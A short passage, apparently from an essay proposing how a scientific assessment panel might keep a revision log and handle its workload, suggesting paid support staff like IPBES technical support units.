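Opponents of the panel would quote such a log as proof that its members keep getting things wrong. Some of that is unavoidable, though the column of reasons would make it harder, since the reason for most entries would be new data. The workload is a greater difficulty, because forty unpaid members could not run all four layers themselves, even if they rewrote only a third of the chapters in depth each year and lightly revised the rest. They would need a few paid scientific staff, like those in the technical support units at IPBES, to watch the literature and prepare the updates, so that the members could spend their time on the judgements.
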